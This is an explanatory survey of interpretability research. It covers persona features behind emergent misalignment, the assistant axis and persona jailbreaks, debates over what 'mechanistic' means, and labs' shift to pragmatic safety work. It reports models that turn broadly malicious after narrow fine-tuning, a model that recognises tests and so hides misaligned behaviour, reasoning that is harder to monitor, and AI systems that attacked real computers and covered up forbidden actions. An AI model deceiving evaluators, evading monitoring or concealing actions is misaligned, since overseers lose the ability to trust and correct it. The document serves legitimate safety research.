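Latent 10, the strongest, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Among the models examined, the change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

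The latent also detected the problem earlier than the 44 questions did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activation rose when only 5% of the examples were bad. The questions didn't reveal misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The effect could be reversed with little further training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

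Wang and colleagues suggested that a model learns many personas in pre-training, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice. Because these personas also behave badly in other ways, the model becomes broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning provided some support for this explanation, because it also produced emergent misalignment even though a model gets only a score for each answer, which is far less information than a set of written examples contains. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

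"Persona" fits some of the ten latents better than others. Several respond to sarcasm, one to scathing reviews and another to first-person narrative, which are styles or genres as much as characters. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it factually wrong more often. No single latent reproduced the mixture of bad behaviour in any of the retrained models. The autoencoder had learned its latents from pre-training text, so it was well suited to finding old concepts that had grown stronger but likely to miss a new one. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability evidence in general has this bias, and compare it to searching under a streetlight.

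Later studies tested the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open models, and steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified its persona subspace before any harmful training and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. This design is stronger because the subspace can't be a by-product of the misalignment it is supposed to explain.

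*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct rather than shifting it from one intact persona to another. The paper proposes an experiment that adds a second objective to the harmful training, to keep the model's answers in other personas unchanged. If the assistant still became malicious while the other personas stayed intact, collapse would not be necessary for the effect.

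### The assistant axis

Whole characters are harder to measure than traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses. The researchers averaged each model's activations over the responses in which it had taken on the role, then looked for the main directions in which these averages varied across roles.

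The main direction ran from roles like bard and ghost to roles like reviewer and consultant. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default assistant, meaning the model with no role to play, was close to the consultant end. On a scale where the most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from that end, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine directions. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average minus the average of the fully played roles. This axis gave nearly the same results as the main direction.

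The sampling may have helped make this direction the main one. Lu and colleagues included separate averages for responses that were fully in character and for responses in which the model played the role but still identified itself as an AI. This built some variation in "assistantness" into the data.

Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. A model told to act as a debugger began to claim a human name and a decade of experience when it was steered away from the assistant end. Steering towards the assistant end made models resist jailbreaks based on personas, which otherwise succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering also affected two base models, which have had no post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered them towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as having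 a religious purpose. So post-training seems to have built the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model could already portray.

Models also moved along the axis without being told to play a role. They stayed near the assistant end in simulated conversations about code and drifted away in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the change from its previous reply (R² of 0.10). Harmful answers were more common away from the assistant end, but they also depended on the role. The demon gave more of them than the angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

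To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum value τ along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, each affected layer's activations become

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), τ is 2 and h is (1, 0). The value of h along the axis is 0.6, which is 1.4 below τ, so the method adds 1.4v to give (1.84, 1.12), whose value is 2. A point already above 2 stays where it is. In two of the models, the method reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

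### Post-training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues combined these results into the persona selection model. In their account, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues. In the strictest version, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

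Bayes' rule shows how a few examples of insecure code could change a model's whole character. Suppose the model initially gives a 98% probability to a competent, honest Assistant, 1.5% to a careless one and 0.5% to a malicious one, and that these characters would write insecure code unasked with probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying each character's initial probability by its probability of writing insecure code gives 0.00098, 0.0015 and 0.0025. After one example, the probabilities of the three characters are about 20%, 30% and 50%, so the malicious Assistant is now the most likely.

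If the user had *asked* for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the code would barely change their probabilities. Consistent with this, researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts largely prevents emergent misalignment, even though the model trains on the same code. This result would be unexpected if the code itself corrupted the model.

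Some odd behaviour is persuasive evidence that the Assistant is built from human characters. OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook, and Claude models refer to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Both are natural for a character based on humans, and a developer would be unlikely to train for either.

Other evidence against the theory is easier to explain away. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make. Marks and colleagues treat such mistakes as the model failing to portray the Assistant well, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will give a scientist character the wrong figure. This is plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as poor portrayal, only a prediction made in advance can test the theory.

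### Simulator or single agent

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. At one extreme, they describe an "operating system" view, in which the model only runs the simulation and all goals belong to the simulated characters. At the other is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, in which the model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate view, a simple "router" mechanism switches between personas, perhaps to keep users engaged, even though no persona has that aim.

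Most results about personas would look the same whichever of these views was right. An agent that plays many parts has to represent them, so it too could have persona vectors and an assistant axis, and steering could change which part it played. The quick reversal of emergent misalignment is harder to explain if a single agent's goals had changed, since 120 examples of secure code seem too few to change them back. But the agent might have learned to give better answers without its goals changing back.

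Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means a probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, including some with the sides of the coin swapped, it favoured the task that Claude prefers. The base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

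A faithful simulator should treat the coin as fair regardless of the Assistant's preferences, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. This is evidence against the strictest operating-system view, but weaker evidence for a single agent, because a general habit of avoiding harmful text would have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax that had no Assistant in it. Outside conversations, Claude models usually behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file.

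A modified coin test could separate these explanations. It would use two harmless tasks, one of which Claude reliably chooses over the other, and place the coin flip in a story about someone with the opposite preference. A faithful simulator would still give each outcome a 50% probability, and so would a model that only avoids harmful text. A bias towards Claude's choice would mean that its preferences affect text it has no part in. Researchers could then repeat the test on an open model while removing the assistant axis from its activations, with random directions as a control. If the bias disappeared only when they removed the axis, it would probably come from the Assistant persona spreading into other characters' text. If the bias remained, researchers would have reason to look for a goal that belongs to no persona.

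## What the word mechanistic has meant, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have applied the word "mechanistic" to reading the weights of curve detectors, pruning circuits and training linear probes. Its original meaning was narrower. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread of 2020 and 2021.

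A saliency map shows which pixels of an image matter most to a network's answer. In a simple version, the value for pixel x_i is the size of the gradient of the class score S:

saliency(i) = |∂S/∂x_i|

If S = 3x₁ − x₂, a saliency map gives the first pixel a value of 3 and the second a value of 1. For a photograph of a dog, the map might highlight the head, but it would not show that the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combines them, as InceptionV1 does. Hu and colleagues note that saliency maps can also look convincing while having little to do with the network's computation.

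In computer vision, the new term "mechanistic" distinguished the Circuits researchers' work from saliency maps, the dominant method. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps, and mostly studied models' internals with probes, attention patterns and neurons. When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, the term no longer distinguished their work from other work in the area.

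### Four senses, and research that fits only some of them

The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns compiled code back into something readable. It did not specify which methods counted. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four senses:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations |
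| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that formed around the term |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

Hewitt and Liang's probes on ELMo are mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, because they read activations without changing them to see what happens.

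ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts in a language model, shows how the cultural sense can override the technical one. It relies on activation patching, a causal method. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, but classed ROME itself as not mechanistic. He offered no strict technical definition, and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

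The broad technical sense has since become common. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a post for newcomers to AI safety, explains that "mech interp" now covers any use of weights or activations to understand a model's behaviour, and that people call the older goal "ambitious mech interp". The post warns that an old claim such as "mech interp would allow us to detect deceptive alignment" may refer to complete reverse engineering rather than probes. One commenter found it perverse to call a linear probe mechanistic if it has nothing to do with mechanisms.

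The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the word in another sense. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes "mechanistic estimators", which would use the structure of a learned algorithm to calculate how often it will behave in a given way. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses. Testers who try 10,000 inputs have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. But if they knew that a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 100, they could multiply the three probabilities and get one in a million without ever seeing a failure. Winer hopes to detect such structure as training adds it, and then to train the model to lower the estimate. The plan doesn't require anyone to understand the structure, whereas reverse engineering was supposed to produce something people could read.

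### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

The narrow technical sense comes from older work on causal explanation. In an influential account from 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. In a toilet cistern, for example, rising water lifts a float, the float moves a lever, and the lever closes a valve. Someone who knows the parts, what each does and how they connect can predict what will happen if the lever bends, which they couldn't do if they knew only the correlation between a high float and a closed valve.

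In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the network (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Kästner and Crook use the Circuits thread as their example. Its work on curve detectors fits the description, since it ended with researchers building a small network by hand.

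They contrast this approach with explainable-AI methods that answer a narrow question for a particular user. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case to identify which inputs mattered. That may be enough for someone choosing between two classifiers, but it does not show how the system will behave in new situations.

Their example of the difference is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important pixels would highlight the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the error by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding also let them predict that other labels would fool the model.

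### How causal abstraction tests a proposed mechanism

A network has too many parts to describe individually, so a useful account of its mechanism has to simplify. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. It requires the two to agree both on ordinary inputs and when an experimenter changes their intermediate steps.

Suppose a network takes in three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs a × (b + c). It might add b and c and then multiply by a, or it might calculate ab and ac separately and then add them. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

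An interchange intervention can distinguish a network that computes ab + ac from one that computes a(b + c). For the input (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 4), both give 14. The experimenter also runs the network on (4, 2, 1) and copies the part of the activity thought to represent ab from this run into the original one. If that part does represent ab, its value changes from 6 to 8, and the answer becomes 8 + 2 × 4 = 16. If it represents b + c instead, its value changes from 7 to 3, and the answer becomes 2 × 3 = 6. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the proposed algorithm predicts the network's answer.

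To run the test, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and the result depends on which maps they allow. Suppose a layer just stores a, b and c, and the network adds b and c later. A flexible enough map can rewrite (2, 3, 4) as (ab, a, c), which is (6, 2, 4). The researchers replace the 6 with 8, and the map turns (8, 2, 4) back into (2, 4, 4). The network then outputs 2 × (4 + 4) = 16, as the wrong algorithm predicts, even though only the map ever calculated ab. No linear map could have done this, because no weighted sum of a, b and c equals ab.

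In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly for an algorithm that identifies indirect objects, even though the models could not identify them.

Powerful probes had raised the same difficulty years earlier. Allowing only linear maps makes the test harder to pass, but it also means assuming the linear representation hypothesis. A network that used the onion code, in which a vector's length matters as well as its direction, might fail the test even if it ran the proposed algorithm. So whether researchers can claim to have found a mechanism depends partly on what they accept as a feature.

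Some causal researchers want a still stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must trace the whole path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude the induction head. The account of it explains how a model finds what followed an earlier token, but not how the model recognises that the text is repeating, or how the head's output leads to a final prediction.

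### Two communities and their separate literatures

Language researchers had been publishing analyses of neural networks since about 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP, and in 2020 ACL, the main conference in their field, added a track for interpretability. The mechanistic community took shape mostly outside these institutions. Many of its members came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, and joined because they believed that AI threatened human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing it at all, for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

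The two groups therefore often missed each other's work. The clearest case is activation patching, which Nanda's guide traced to ROME in 2022, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had also studied sparse codes since at least 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked on social media that it was again "that time of the year when we reinvent probing". Another, Yonatan Belinkov, praised a 2023 paper on controlling models through their representations but complained that it ignored about five years of work on the topic.

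Saphra and Wiegreffe did their earlier research in the older community, and much of their evidence for the conflict comes from such posts. The dates are easy to check, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real advances. For example, earlier studies had described single attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together.

Losing the criticisms of a method probably does more harm than reinventing the method, which wastes some effort. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their history of language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would not have learned that probes had seemed to work on random vectors. This may partly explain why researchers did not run a similar test of autoencoder scores in large models until 2025.

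### Funding, training, venues, tools and laboratories

These histories suggest that factors other than terminology, such as funding and training, may explain research agendas. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS has brought many newcomers into the field since 2021. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

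Funding and training explain this growth better than they explain what people studied, because a grant for mechanistic interpretability could pay for work on neurons, circuits or autoencoders. The communities published in separate venues, which explains why they overlooked each other's results but not why researchers preferred one unit of analysis to another.

The influence of a few laboratories better explains which topics researchers chose. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that whatever Anthropic works on often becomes a focus for the whole community, and they list about a dozen follow-ups to its 2023 autoencoder study within a year. Earlier work on sparse codes had used a similar idea but attracted far less attention. This comparison does not isolate the effect of Anthropic's prestige, however, because by 2023 language models were far more capable and Anthropic had also supplied a term, "superposition",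 that made sparse autoencoders seem like the solution to a problem. Tools mattered too, since much of the later testing depended on autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released.

Companies are also increasingly interested in the field. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

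Two pieces of evidence suggest that the word "mechanistic" followed research more than led it. First, many language researchers adopted the label after the newcomers had attracted money, students and attention. If the label had determined how people worked, their methods should have changed, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the two communities' methods were often similar, although some interests still differed, such as the older community's use of linguistics. Second, Olah coined the term to exclude gradient-based attribution, or saliency, yet mechanistic researchers later adopted this method as one of their own tools.

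Calling a paper "mechanistic" mostly signaled that it belonged to a particular research community. The label could affect who read and funded the work without affecting the design of the experiment. The term "feature" influenced research more directly, because researchers built its definitions into scores and training objectives.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense of a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* recounts that Lee Sharkey disagreed in 2025, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience. The inheritance included the idea that networks represent things in the world, with simple properties in early layers and abstract ones in later layers. It also included methods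 such as ablating a neuron, which is much like damaging brain tissue, and a standard of success. Neuroscientists had celebrated a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later celebrated an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

In Sharkey's history, a first wave of research treated neurons as features, until polysemantic neurons undermined that approach. A second wave, from 2022, treated features as directions. It had problems because nobody could define a feature precisely, autoencoders kept splitting features into finer ones, and Google DeepMind's results on harmful requests were disappointing.

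Sharkey's proposed replacement makes the mechanism the basic unit. It relies on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. A mechanism is a component that one can remove, on inputs where it isn't needed, without changing the output. For example, the weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of two matrices, the first with every entry equal to 1.5 and the second with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The second contributes nothing for the input (1, 1), so one can remove it there, and one can remove the first for the input (1, −1) for the same reason. Each component involves both neurons, so a search through single neurons would find neither.

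This definition is falsifiable and more precise than most definitions of a feature. It also changes a feature from a part of the network to a property of the input that activates a mechanism. In 2025, though, the method did not yet scale well enough for researchers to show that it solved the second wave's problems in practice.

Sharkey and Olah's group could both be right, because they emphasise different parts of Kuhn's idea of a paradigm. Researchers shared assumptions about representation but did not agree on what would count as a successful explanation. Trying many approaches makes sense if the field lacks a paradigm, but if it inherited a flawed one, researchers should identify and replace the faulty assumptions.

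### Stricter definitions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to settle what counts as an explanation in this field. They set four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling around it. Reading a model's written reasoning does not qualify.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
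- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a statement of what a part is for.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. In the arithmetic example, both algorithms are behaviourally faithful. But for the input (2, 3, 4), one has an intermediate value of 7 and the other has 6 and 8, so at most one is explanatorily faithful to a given network.

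Applied strictly, the ban on gaps would disqualify most published circuits, which leave out MLPs or take attention weights as given. Matching steps also requires a map between the explanation and the activations, so Sutter and colleagues' result applies here too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every explanation depends on theory, and that the right level of precision depends on the explanation's purpose, with steering a model requiring less detail than guaranteeing its safety. They also admit that the whole enterprise rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise.

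In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed rules for what researchers can infer from their evidence, rather than criteria for what counts as mechanistic. They distinguish between showing that a part matters, showing what it does, and showing how the parts are organised. Their examples come from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself does. Ablating an attention head can mislead researchers in a similar way, because later parts of the model may compensate.

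Their example of organisation concerns mice preparing to move, when both halves of the brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. So each half could keep the preparation going alone and restore the other, which no experiment on a single half could have established. The same design would help researchers study backup heads and duplicate circuits in language models.

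Hu and colleagues' approach seems more useful for everyday research, because it lets a study answer one of these questions and leave the rest open. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, the same study would give an incomplete explanation and might not count as mechanistic.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

While philosophers were tightening the definition, one of the largest teams in the field changed its goal. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They described the new work as broader than mechanistic interpretability and said the name did not matter.

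In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, partly because it detected that they were tests. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda stressed that this success needed only a subtraction, and that years of work on reverse engineering had contributed nothing to it. The subtraction may also have changed other things about the model, so 8% may not be the rate with real users.

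Nanda's other example was the team's work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and Nanda felt that it learned little. The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

Nanda's team now counts a project as successful if it makes progress on a proxy task. A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt today and that tracks something they will need later, such as stopping future models from detecting when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether this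 has produced results that a proxy task can confirm.

### The case for the ambitious goal

A commenter quoted in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that complete understanding could offer guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, whereas pragmatic work seems only to strengthen existing safety methods. The possible guarantees are a good reason to want complete understanding, but they don't make it more likely to be achieved. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

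The two sides also disagree about the value of partial understanding. Guaranteeing that a model is honest requires a nearly complete account of how it works, since the unexplained part could produce deception. But a monitor that catches half of all deceptive answers is useful even if nobody can explain the other half. People who expect complete understanding to remain impossible therefore have a strong reason to prefer the pragmatic approach, unless they think partial safeguards will fail against very capable AI.

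Another defence is that understanding can prove useful in ways nobody planned. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. That discovery might not have improved results on a proxy task chosen in 2021. Such examples show that basic research can be useful, but they don't show that reverse engineering has to be complete.

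Success on a proxy may also fail to carry over to the real problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, warns that a tool that puts a model's thoughts into words may describe thoughts the model didn't have, and urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. Joshi and colleagues instead treat causal inference as a complement to pragmatic work, because it can specify when a result on a proxy should generalise.

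*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach. The effort was still small, but a year later it had gained an important supporter.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had done more than any other team to promote the goal of complete decomposition. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues some basic research, including descriptions of how models think at other levels of abstraction.

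Lindsey's reasons mostly concern changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People may therefore catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to explain why they did so.

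For this team, success now means catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and anticipating how training will shape a model. These aims require different amounts of explanation. A probe that reliably flags attempted cover-ups would succeed at monitoring even if nobody knew how the model decides to attempt one. Investigating a particular incident requires much more explanation, because investigators need to know whether the model would have acted differently on that occasion if some internal state had been different. Joshi and colleagues put such counterfactual claims at the top of their scale of causal questions, and consider them largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision.
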